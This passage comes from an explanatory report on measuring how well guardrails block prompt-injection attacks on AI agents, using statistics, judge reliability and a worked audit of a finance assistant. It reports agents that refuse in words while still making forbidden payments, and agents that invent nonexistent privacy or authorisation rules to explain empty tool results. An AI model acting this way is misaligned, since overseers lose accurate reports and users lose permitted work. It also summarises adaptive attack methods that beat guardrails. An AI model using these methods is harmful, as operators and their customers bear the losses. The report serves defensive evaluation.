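These people were also misusing AI tools they had chosen themselves rather than attacking a company's agent. One of them switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, which isn't an option for someone who wants a particular company's finance assistant to pay them. Because simply claiming permission so often worked, most of the people in the logs had little reason to try anything harder. The logs are a good reason to include such claims in a script library, but they don't show much about what attackers would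 do once those claims stopped working.

### Successful methods spread

Attacks that need an expert today may soon not need one. Once someone finds a working attack, others can copy it and software can adapt it. On Gemini, the search attack made a median of 13 to 46 attempts before its first success, depending on the defence. Ma and colleagues needed only a rented language model and six rewrites, and they have released their software and a library of ready-made injections for testing defences.

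Talos expects private attack toolkits to multiply because people can now build them with AI and have agents analyse the logs to improve them. It describes one toolkit that ran several campaigns over months and could go from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold without human help. That toolkit attacked ordinary computer systems, so it shows that criminals are automating their work but not that they are automating attacks on guardrails.

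Copying also has limits, since most of Security Arena's recorded attacks failed when replayed on a different model. None of this evidence shows how quickly a new method becomes common. The reply is still persuasive for any agent that will be used for years, because its guardrail will face attacks that didn't exist when the company tested it.

How strong the test attacker should be depends on what the agent can do and what a real attacker could see. For an assistant that only drafts internal notes, common attacks may be enough. An agent that can make payments needs to be tested against an attacker who adapts, gets the feedback a real attacker would get, and has at least as many attempts as a real attacker could make before the operator noticed. A stronger attacker is useful for finding weaknesses, but its ASR doesn't predict losses. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack's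 success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so allowing many more may add little.

Any published attack success rate should come with a description of the attacker. The rate against PIGuard was 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the attacker could make up to 800 queries and see confidence scores, but 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash against AutoDojo's six rewrites. The number of attempts explains only part of the gap, because the models also differed and AutoDojo needed one injection to work across many users' requests.

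### Progent and the single template

Progent, a system of tool-call rules, has held up better than most guardrails. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so the check can't be bypassed with persuasive text, but a language model writes the rules for each task and may loosen them as the agent works.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent in three AgentDojo environments using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote one attack template aimed at the model that writes the rules and ran the whole test three times.

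| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, new template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly reduced the standard attack's success, and the new template did no better on average. But the researchers designed the template with Progent in mind and did not revise it after seeing it fail, so it was closer to a new scripted attack than to the adaptive attacks that broke the other defences.

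A guardrail that stops one template may still fail against others. Suppose 30% of the templates an attacker might try would beat the guardrail. A single template chosen at random would fail 70% of the time, but ten chosen independently would all fail only about 3% of the time. Running the same template three times doesn't help much, because it measures the agent's consistency rather than how well the guardrail handles other attacks.

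The template may simply have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the request to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. They didn't test this by running the new template without Progent. If its ASR without Progent had been only 3%, the 2.6% with Progent would be almost no evidence that the defence worked.

Under the standard attack, the agent also completed only 27.1% of its users' tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was less able to do anything. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, but they disclose most of these limits and call the result preliminary.

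At least two other adaptive tests of a policy-based monitor have been published, although Toyoda and colleagues call this the only one. *Progent* (2025), which introduced the guardrail, tried three kinds of adaptive attack, one of them automated, and simulated a careless user who approved every change to the rules. The attacks raised the ASR only marginally. The AutoDojo test, which revised its attacks in response to results, is much better evidence than the single template. In that test, Progent's ASR on GPT-4o mini was 7.7%, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent.

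It makes sense that Progent would be harder to beat than a filter, because new wording can't change what a rule permits unless it also fools the model that writes the rules. The remaining danger is an attack that needs only permitted actions. If the rules let the finance assistant pay an approved supplier any amount, a forged invoice from that supplier could still cost the company money. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks restricted to permitted tools, but list this as their next experiment.

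## Deciding whether an attack was blocked

Progent's low attack success rate (ASR) may be partly due to the agent doing less overall. Other block rates are open to the same doubt, because a harness can record a block even when nothing blocked the attack. The judge must assign every trial a category, so the rate depends on which categories are available and on the judge's mistakes.

### Outcomes between a block and a breach

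Suppose a tester runs 200 attacks on the finance assistant, each aimed at a payment to an unlisted firm. In 120 of them, the assistant refuses and makes no forbidden call. In 20, it agrees and pays, which is a breach. These clear cases give a block rate of 120 out of 140, or 85.7%.

The other 60 trials have less clear outcomes, which fall into five groups. The table shows the block rate after adding each group to the 140 clear trials, either as blocks or as breaches. Excluding a group leaves the rate at 85.7%.

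| Outcome | Trials | Counted as blocks | Counted as breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial help: the agent drafts the payment but doesn't send it | 15 | 87.1% | 77.4% |
| The agent refuses in its reply but makes the payment | 6 | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| Failed tool call: the agent tries to pay and the tool returns an error | 12 | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Timeout or crash | 10 | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| The attacker loses its goal and never asks for the payment | 17 | 87.3% | 76.4% |
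| All five groups | 60 | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The same recordings can therefore support any block rate from 60% to 90%, so the tester should settle the rules before seeing the results.

Whether partial help counts as a successful attack depends on the forbidden outcome. A draft payment is harmless if a person checks every draft, but not if the company sends drafts automatically. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android apps, counts partial execution as a successful attack because the agent has already taken a critical step towards the harm. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, lets its judge answer "ambiguous" when the evidence is insufficient. That is better than forcing a guess, provided the tester reports how many trials got the label.

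If an agent refuses in its reply but still takes the forbidden action, the trial counts as a breach. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that separate rates for refusals and harmful actions don't show how often the two coincide. If an agent refuses in 60% of trials and takes the forbidden action in 80%, both happen in between 40% and 60% of trials. Chat-only tests can't replace checking the action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, found that tool behaviour didn't match the refusal for up to 66% of the requests refused in chat. Scoring the final state of the files, as Boiling the Frog does, avoids relying on the reply.

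How to score a failed tool call depends on why it failed. If a guardrail rejected the payment, the system blocked the attack even though the model tried to carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira, who score attempts, found that models made them at the same rate with enforcement on or off. If the payment tool had a fault, the trial still counts against the model but provides no evidence about the guardrail.

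An apparent refusal can come from a broken tool. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes agents that receive an empty result from a tool and then blame a privacy or authorisation rule that doesn't exist. A judge that reads only the reply would probably record such a reply as a refusal.

It is usually best to exclude a run that times out and repeat it. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied Agent Security Bench, which scores every failed run as a failed attack. When the model server rejected every request, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such runs.

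Excluding a few runs because of errors does little harm. Cartagena and Teixeira dropped 76 of 17,496 runs, or 0.4%. But if a guardrail makes the agent crash during attacks, excluding those runs hides one of the guardrail's effects. A tester who compares runs with the guardrail on and off should report how many were excluded from each group.

An agent may also avoid the forbidden action without recognising the attack, as GPT-5.3 may have done in the Codex scaffold. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that adds instructions to the prompt. On the agent where it worked best, 69% of the attacks it stopped ended with no tool call. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attempts to make agents misuse resources such as tools. Safety concerns accounted for only 50.7% of the failed attacks on GPT-5.5. In another 41.3%, the agent never used the target resource and didn't clearly refuse on safety grounds,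 and in the remaining 8.0% it tried to use the resource and failed.

For the finance assistant, a reasonable rule would count drafts as blocks and attempted payments as breaches, and exclude timeouts and trials in which the attacker lost its goal. That gives 135 blocks and 38 breaches, a block rate of 78.0%. Because this rule tests the model's behaviour, it counts an attempted payment as a breach even if the guardrail stopped it, whereas a test of the whole system would count that as a block.

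### Attackers that lose their goal

An attacker model can refuse to write an attack, leaving the agent with nothing to resist. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three chat models using a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on harmful requests.

In early runs of 30 turns, the attacker gradually abandoned its goal and copied the target model's polite tone. This usually happened after about 15 turns, and by turns 20 to 30 the attacker was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift. He thinks it happened because the attacker had been trained only on single messages, and a long history of helpful replies led it to write the same way. A tester who counted all 30 turns would greatly overestimate how much pressure the target had resisted.

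For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker to keep to its goal. The attacker still refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. He warns that these lost turns make Gemini look more resistant. He is right in principle, but the effect is probably small. The paper describes the loss as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but its averages imply that Gemini's five conversations had 41 turns in total.

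In an adaptive test, the attacker's messages can drift away from the attack's goal, which can't happen with a fixed script. A second check should therefore confirm that each message still pursues the goal, so that the report can give the number of attacks that actually reached the agent.

### Three judges and a five-point scale

The same experiment measured how often three AI judges agreed. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 for partial help. A breach required a median score of at least 4, which four of the 15 conversations reached.

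The later version of *ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, reports the pairwise agreement rate, which is the share of rounds in which two judges gave identical scores. The rate was 0.41 for Claude and Gemini, 0.52 for Gemini and GPT-5.2, and 0.60 for Claude and GPT-5.2. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. About 40% of all scores were 1 and 45% were 2. Two judges scoring at random in those proportions would agree about 38% of the time, so the lowest rate may be barely better than chance.

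Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

The low agreement has a limited effect on the block rate because most disagreements were over whether a refusal was hard or soft, and both count as blocks. In a soft refusal, the model acknowledges the topic but withholds the details. All three judges scored the decisive reply at 4 or 5 in each of the four breaches.

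The test used only 15 conversations, which is too few to establish how reliable the judges are on difficult cases or whether having each model judge its own replies biased the scores. The two versions of the paper also differ on whether the judges saw the earlier conversation, which matters when a reply is harmful only in combination with previous ones.

### Eight evaluators and the same replies

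*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, shows that the choice of judge can change a conclusion. It reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, of which only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators from this literature to 2,080 replies from two older chat models. One of the researchers labelled by hand the 1,040 replies to an attack called GCG and found 48 successes. The table shows the results for five of the evaluators on those replies. A false alarm is a failed attack that the evaluator counted as a success.

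| Evaluator | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

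Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 when the HarmBench classifier judges the replies, but less safe when OpenAI Moderation does. The human labels show little difference between the models. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and it was mostly due to misclassified replies. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human labeler did not flag, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

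Some scoring methods disagree because they define a successful attack differently. If a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, a search for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as successful, while a judge that checks whether the text could plausibly cause harm may count it as failed.

The ASR can also depend on the cutoff score for counting an attack as successful. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. With another judge, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the ASR was between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tried, because most scores were near 0 or 10.

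One person provided the human labels, and the replies were text rather than actions. For agents, disputes over whether an attack was blocked mainly affect free-text replies and partly completed tasks.

### When two success rates can be compared

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons fail for this reason. For one ASR to show that an agent is safer than another, or that an attack is stronger, four things should match:

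- **Goal.** Both tests should draw on the same attack goals, which Cisco's study did not pair, and the goals should really be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful political requests from an earlier study and found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy.
- **Success criterion.** Both tests should count the same outcomes as breaches, and their judges should apply the criterion equally accurately.
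- **Attempt budget.** The attacker should have the same number of tries at each goal.
- **Way of combining attempts.** Both rates should treat repeated tries alike, for example by averaging them or by counting a goal as reached if any try succeeds.

The way results are combined across attack templates can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose three templates each work on 20 of 100 goals, with no overlap. The average ASR and the best template's ASR are both 20%. If a goal counts as reached when any template works, the ASR is 60%.

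One of their examples is a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported an ASR of 89% for that method and 31% for GCG. But GCG got only one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight at each of 49 model settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one.

By the formula for repeated attempts, an attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. If all requests were equally difficult, a 0.56% chance per reply would be enough to produce the reported 89%. We therefore can't tell from the two published rates which attack is better. A fairer test would also count GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 of the 500 versions it produced for that request succeeded.

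Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone by sending each plain harmful request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with the randomness of its replies set high. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the strongest of 17 specialised attacks reached 88%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a new attack should have to beat simple repetition.

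For agents, the tester should also keep the harness settings the same. Bounite and Iklassov found that the order in which Agent Security Bench listed the tools changed the ASR by up to 19 percentage points. The gap between two agents was 0.4 points with one order and 12.6 points with the other. Changing only a random seed, which affected the tool order, changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts but moved its ASR by at most five points, because most of the changes cancelled out. A developer who compares two releases script by script could easily mistake such changes for the effects of an update.

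### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's errors distort the ASR in a way that a tester can estimate. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. Specificity is the share of truly failed attacks that it counts as failures. The observed ASR combines the successes that the judge catches with its false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

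Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true ASR} = \frac{\text{observed ASR} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The formula comes from work on medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends it for model judges. The formula assumes the judge does better than chance, which makes the denominator positive.

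If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed ASR of 5% implies a true ASR of 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. In 1,000 trials, the judge would correctly flag about 21 of the 24 real successes and wrongly flag about 29 failed attacks. These error rates are realistic, since they match those of the search for refusal phrases in the comparison by Wan and colleagues.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.995 misses many successful attacks but seldom counts a failed attack as a success. With this judge, the same observed 5% implies a true ASR of 0.045 / 0.695, or about 6.5%. If every trial is either a block or a breach, an observed block rate of 95% could mean a true block rate of 97.6% with the other judge and 93.5% with this one.

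Specificity matters most when attacks rarely succeed, because nearly every trial could then produce a false alarm. If the observed ASR were 2% and the specificity 0.97, the formula would give a negative number. That usually means the specificity estimate is too low or the sample is too small, and it doesn't show that the agent is perfectly safe.

### Labelling a sample by hand

To estimate the two values, people label some of the trials without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester compares their labels with the verdicts. A purely random sample may contain very few successful attacks, so labeling more of the trials that the judge flagged is often better.

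Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 trials. People label all 50 and find 20 real successes. They also label a random fifth of the other 950 (190 trials) and find one success that the judge missed. This suggests that the judge missed about five successes among the 950, so there are about 25 real successes in total. The sensitivity is 20 / 25, or 0.80. Of the 975 real failures, the judge correctly rejected 945, so the specificity is 0.969. The formula then gives a true ASR of 2.5%, which matches the direct estimate of 25 in 1,000.

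The estimate is fragile because each missed success in the sample counts as five. Small samples of failed attacks cause a similar problem. With 100 labelled failures, three false alarms give a specificity of 0.97 and, in the earlier example, a true ASR of 2.4%. Two false alarms would give 3.6%, and four would give 1.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case from film recommendations in which specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Lee and colleagues provide a 95% interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the test's own sampling error.

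The formula still works when attacks succeed more often in the test than in the labelled sample, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. These may well differ between attack types. For the finance assistant, a rule that compares each payee with the approved list would catch every direct payment to an unlisted firm but miss an attack that first gets the firm added to the list. The rule's sensitivity would be 1 for the first type of attack and 0 for the second, so an average would be inaccurate for both.

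Correcting a classifier's ASR with error rates measured on a different model can make it less accurate. The HarmBench classifier missed 5 of the 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but 16 of the 26 on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were requests for misinformation. Its uncorrected ASR for Llama 3 was 1.9%, compared with 5.0% from the human labels. Applying the sensitivity and specificity measured on Llama 2 would lower the 1.9% to 0.9%, further from the human figure.

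*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with judges of exam answers. It measures a judge's quality by the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3. Using the same judge error rates for two models can reverse which one appears better, and a small denominator magnifies the mistake.

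A tester should therefore label a separate sample for each type of attack and each agent in a comparison. If a judge's denominator is close to zero for one of them, no correction will make the result reliable, and the tester must use a better judge or label those trials by hand.

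## A worked audit: what a 97% block rate means

A block rate can mislead even if the judge labels every trial correctly. Its meaning also depends on how many different attacks the tester ran, which of them succeeded, and how rare attacks are in real use. The invented test report below shows how an auditor could check these points.

### The invented report

A company tests its finance assistant with 60 attack scripts while the guardrail is on. It runs each script five times, always in a fresh session with the original files. The system blocks 291 of the 300 conversations, and the other nine end in a forbidden action. No run crashes, and staff check every verdict by hand, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for judge errors. The company also runs 100 legitimate conversations once each, and the guardrail blocks one of them. The headline result is that the assistant blocks 97% of attacks.

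### The Wilson interval

The breach rate is 9 out of 300, or 3%. Another 300 conversations would probably give a slightly different rate, so the auditor wants the range of true rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval is a good way to find that range.

Suppose for now that the conversations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. If the true breach rate is $p$, the observed rate $\hat p$ will fall within 1.96 standard errors of it in about 95% of tests. The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ that passes this check:

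$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For $\hat p = 0.03$ and $n = 300$, the interval is 1.6% to 5.6%, so the block rate could be from 94.4% to 98.4%. If the true breach rate were 5.6%, the company would expect about 17 breaches, with a standard deviation of 4, so the nine it observed would be about two standard deviations below the expected count. If the rate were 1.6%, it would expect about five, and nine would be about two standard deviations above.

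A simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 1.1% to 4.9%, but it works badly when breaches are rare. With 2 breaches in 60 trials, the lower end of the interval is below zero. With no breaches, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the breach rate is known to be exactly zero.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends reporting an interval with almost every evaluation result. Its example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED doesn't name its method, but the Wilson formula gives the same range.

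### Nine breaches from two scripts

The auditor now asks for the results for each script. All nine breaches came from two of the 60 scripts. Script 17 got the agent to pay an unlisted firm in all five runs, and script 42 got it to email a list of invoices to an outsider in four of five.

The interval of 1.6% to 5.6% assumes that every run is a new attack. But after script 17 has got through twice, a third success adds almost no information about other attacks. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, puts the choice of a unit of analysis near the start of an evaluation, right after the claim and the hypothesis. If the company's claim is about how many attacks its assistant can stop, the natural unit is the script. Two of the 60 scripts got through, or 3.3%, which is close to the earlier estimate, but the Wilson interval is now 0.9% to 11.4%, with an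 upper end about twice as high as before.

Statisticians measure the loss of information from related trials with the design effect. With $m$ runs of each script, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the runs of one script are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scripts, and 1 if they always end the same way. In this test $\rho$ is about 0.887, so the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.887 = 4.55$. The 300 conversations therefore give about as much information as $300 / 4.55 \approx 66$ independent ones. With 66 as the sample size, the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 10.3%, close to the interval for scripts. The estimate of $\rho$ is imprecise because only two scripts succeeded, and counting by script is simpler.

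Running each script 100 times instead of five would raise the effective number only from 66 to 68. More runs do help to measure a particular script's success rate. A script that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 45%, so the company can't be sure that the other 58 are harmless.

A very different agent could have the same 97% block rate. If nine scripts had got through once each, the results would look as if every run of every script had a 3% chance of success. The original interval would then be about right, and an attacker repeating any one script would need 23 tries for an even chance of a breach. In the invented test, an attacker who finds script 17 or 42 nearly always gets through. Script 42, the weaker of the two, succeeds on 80% of attempts, so it has a 96% chance of getting through within two.

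"Nearly always" rests on only ten runs, and nine successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The auditor also chose these scripts because they had succeeded, and Security Arena's successful attacks worked in only two thirds of replays. Rerunning each script 20 times would be an easy way to find out whether they nearly always succeed.

Scripts can also be related to each other. If one person wrote all 60 by rewording 12 ideas, the test might provide little more evidence than 12 independent attacks would. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to look for variety in test items, because shared quirks can affect the results.

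### Known scripts or future attacks

The right interval also depends on whether the company wants to know about these 60 scripts or about attacks in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the latter need a wider interval because they must account for the choice of questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

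An auditor nearly always cares about future attacks, so the wider interval is the relevant one. Even that interval is optimistic, because nobody can draw scripts at random from all the attacks that criminals will try. The range of 0.9% to 11.4% applies to other scripts the same people might write in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly note that confidence intervals account for sampling variation but can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

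NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and separate the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a related statistical framework called HiBayES. Such models are useful for large tests in which many attacks succeed. Here only two of the 60 scripts succeeded, so the estimates would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

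### What zero breaches would prove

Suppose the company fixes both faults and runs 60 new, independent scripts once each, and none gets through. If the true breach rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{60}$. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

So a perfect score on 60 scripts is still compatible with a breach rate of nearly 5%. If the rate were that high, an attacker who tried ten different scripts would have about a 40% chance of success. A handy approximation for the bound is $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. (This is a one-sided bound. The two-sided Wilson interval for the same result reaches 6.0%.)

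| Independent scripts, none successful | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If runs of the same script nearly always end the same way, a company that runs 60 scripts five times each without a breach should use the row for 60, not the row for 300. Supporting a claim of 99% safety takes about 300 attacks that really differ, and few companies have written that many.

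### A later release with three breaches

Some months later, the company runs the original 60 scripts on a new release, again five times each, and gets three breaches instead of nine. It announces that successful attacks have fallen by two thirds.

The difference could easily be due to chance. If the two releases were equally vulnerable and all 600 conversations were independent, 12 breaches would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 3 about one time in seven. The conversations aren't independent, so the evidence of a general improvement is even weaker.

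The total also doesn't show which scripts changed. Suppose script 17 used to get through in all five runs and now gets through in none, while script 42 has gone from four runs to three. The fault behind script 17 is probably gone, because a script that gets through every time should not suddenly fail five times in a row. The change in script 42 is too small to mean anything.

Or perhaps both old scripts now fail, and three others each got through once. In that case, the company has fixed two serious faults, but more scripts get through than before. The new release may have introduced these weaknesses, or the earlier test may have missed them, because a script with a 20% success rate has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row.

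ISED compares models by checking whether their intervals overlap, and warns that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not show a real difference. This is only a rough guide, since two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. When both releases are run on the same scripts, counting the scripts whose outcome changed is better, as in the comparison of agents with and without a guardrail. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, six scripts would have to improve, with none getting worse, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only two scripts got through in the first release, so no improvement on these 60 could meet that standard.

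NAAIMES suggests power analysis, which estimates how large a test must be to detect a given effect. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting when the share of scripts that get through falls from 3% to 1%. It would need about 770 independent scripts per release if each release faced a different set. If both faced the same set and the update let through no script that was blocked before, about 400 would be enough.

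### Tuning, held-out scripts and new scripts

Anthropic (2024) points out that one model may beat another only because of luck in the choice of questions. Using the same scripts for both releases removes some of that luck, but it creates another problem when the developers know the scripts.

The company's developers have presumably read the logs for scripts 17 and 42. They could reduce the number of breaches by adding a rule that recognises those two conversations, even if every other attack worked as well as before.

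Selection has a similar effect. A guardrail that lets 5% of attacks through has about a 5% chance of blocking all 60 scripts in an independent set. A developer who tries ten such guardrails, each on its own 60 scripts, has a 38% chance that at least one blocks them all. If the report mentions only that one, the auditor can't know that it was the best of ten.

Held-out scripts, which the developers never see, help with both problems. Suppose the company had kept back another 60 and got these results:

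| Scripts that got through | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| 60 known scripts | 2 | 0 |
| 60 held-out scripts | 3 | 3 |

This pattern fits a guardrail that has improved only on the scripts its developers know. The numbers are too small to confirm this, but they don't support a claim of general improvement.

The held-out set needs to be fairly large. With only 20 scripts, a perfect score still leaves an upper bound of 14% on the share of attacks that get through. ISED leaves open how much of a test to withhold, but argues that it must be a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially. It focuses mainly on the risk that public questions will end up in a model's training data, which also applies to public attack scripts.

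A held-out set becomes less reliable with use. Once developers have read a conversation from it, that script counts as known, and the company needs a replacement. Even reporting only the score leaks some information if developers keep adjusting the guardrail until the score improves. New scripts should come from different writers, recent incidents and newly published attacks.

When the company changes the set of scripts, it should also run the old release on the new scripts. Suppose 5 of 60 new scripts get through on the new release, compared with 2 of 60 in the original test. If 7 of the new scripts get through on the old release, the new scripts are probably harder, and there is no sign that the agent has got worse.

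An outside organisation can keep the scripts more reliably than the team under test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data their developers can't see. It starts with models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet offer a test for a finance assistant. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that his company therefore kept the data for a new chemistry test private. (CAISSI is the new name for CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking tests.)

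### How many blocks stop an attack

The guardrail also blocked 1 of the 100 legitimate conversations. That may sound minor, but legitimate conversations vastly outnumber attacks in ordinary use. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. If the guardrail performs as it did in the test, the results are:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 97 | 3 | 100 |
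| Legitimate conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,096 | 989,904 | 1,000,000 |

Only 97 of the 10,096 blocks stop an attack, or about 1 in 104. The same calculation as a formula is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{block}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.97}{0.0001 \times 0.97 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96\%$$

In the test, by contrast, 291 of 292 blocks were correct, because three quarters of the test conversations were attacks. That figure can't be used to estimate how often a block will be correct in real use.

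Raising the block rate from 97% to 100% would increase the share of blocks that stop an attack only from 0.96% to 0.99%. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase that share to 8.8%, and a false positive rate of 0.01% would increase it to 49%.

The test also gives an imprecise estimate of the false positive rate. One block in 100 legitimate conversations has a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, so the million conversations could contain from about 1,800 to 54,000 wrongful blocks. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 legitimate conversations with no blocks. Few companies will write that many, but they could have people check a sample of blocks from real use.

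A guardrail can be worth having even if most of its blocks are false alarms. This one blocks about 103 legitimate conversations for every attack it stops. If each wrongful block wastes $2 of someone's time, stopping an attack costs about $206. That is cheap if the attack would have stolen $50,000 and expensive if it would only have made the assistant write a poem. The cost per prevented attack is higher if the agent would have refused some of the 97 blocked attacks anyway, which a run with the guardrail off would show. Staff who review about a hundred false alarms for each real attack may also start approving blocked conversations without reading them.

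The share of conversations that are attacks can change quickly. If it rose to 1 in 100 during a campaign, about half of the blocks would be correct, even though the guardrail would be no better.

Attackers may also favour the scripts that work. The 97% block rate weights all 60 scripts equally, but if half of the 100 attacks used script 17, about 50 would succeed.

### What the report must disclose

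Official guidance covers only part of what this audit needs. NAAIMES published its recommendations in July 2026, but they exclude red-team tests, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers agent systems, but only in automated benchmark tests. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond what a benchmark can support.

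ISED's advice is broader. It asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. For a scripted attack test, an auditor needs at least the following:

| Disclosure | What to include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model, guardrail, scaffold, system prompt, settings and test dates | A change to any of them can change the result |
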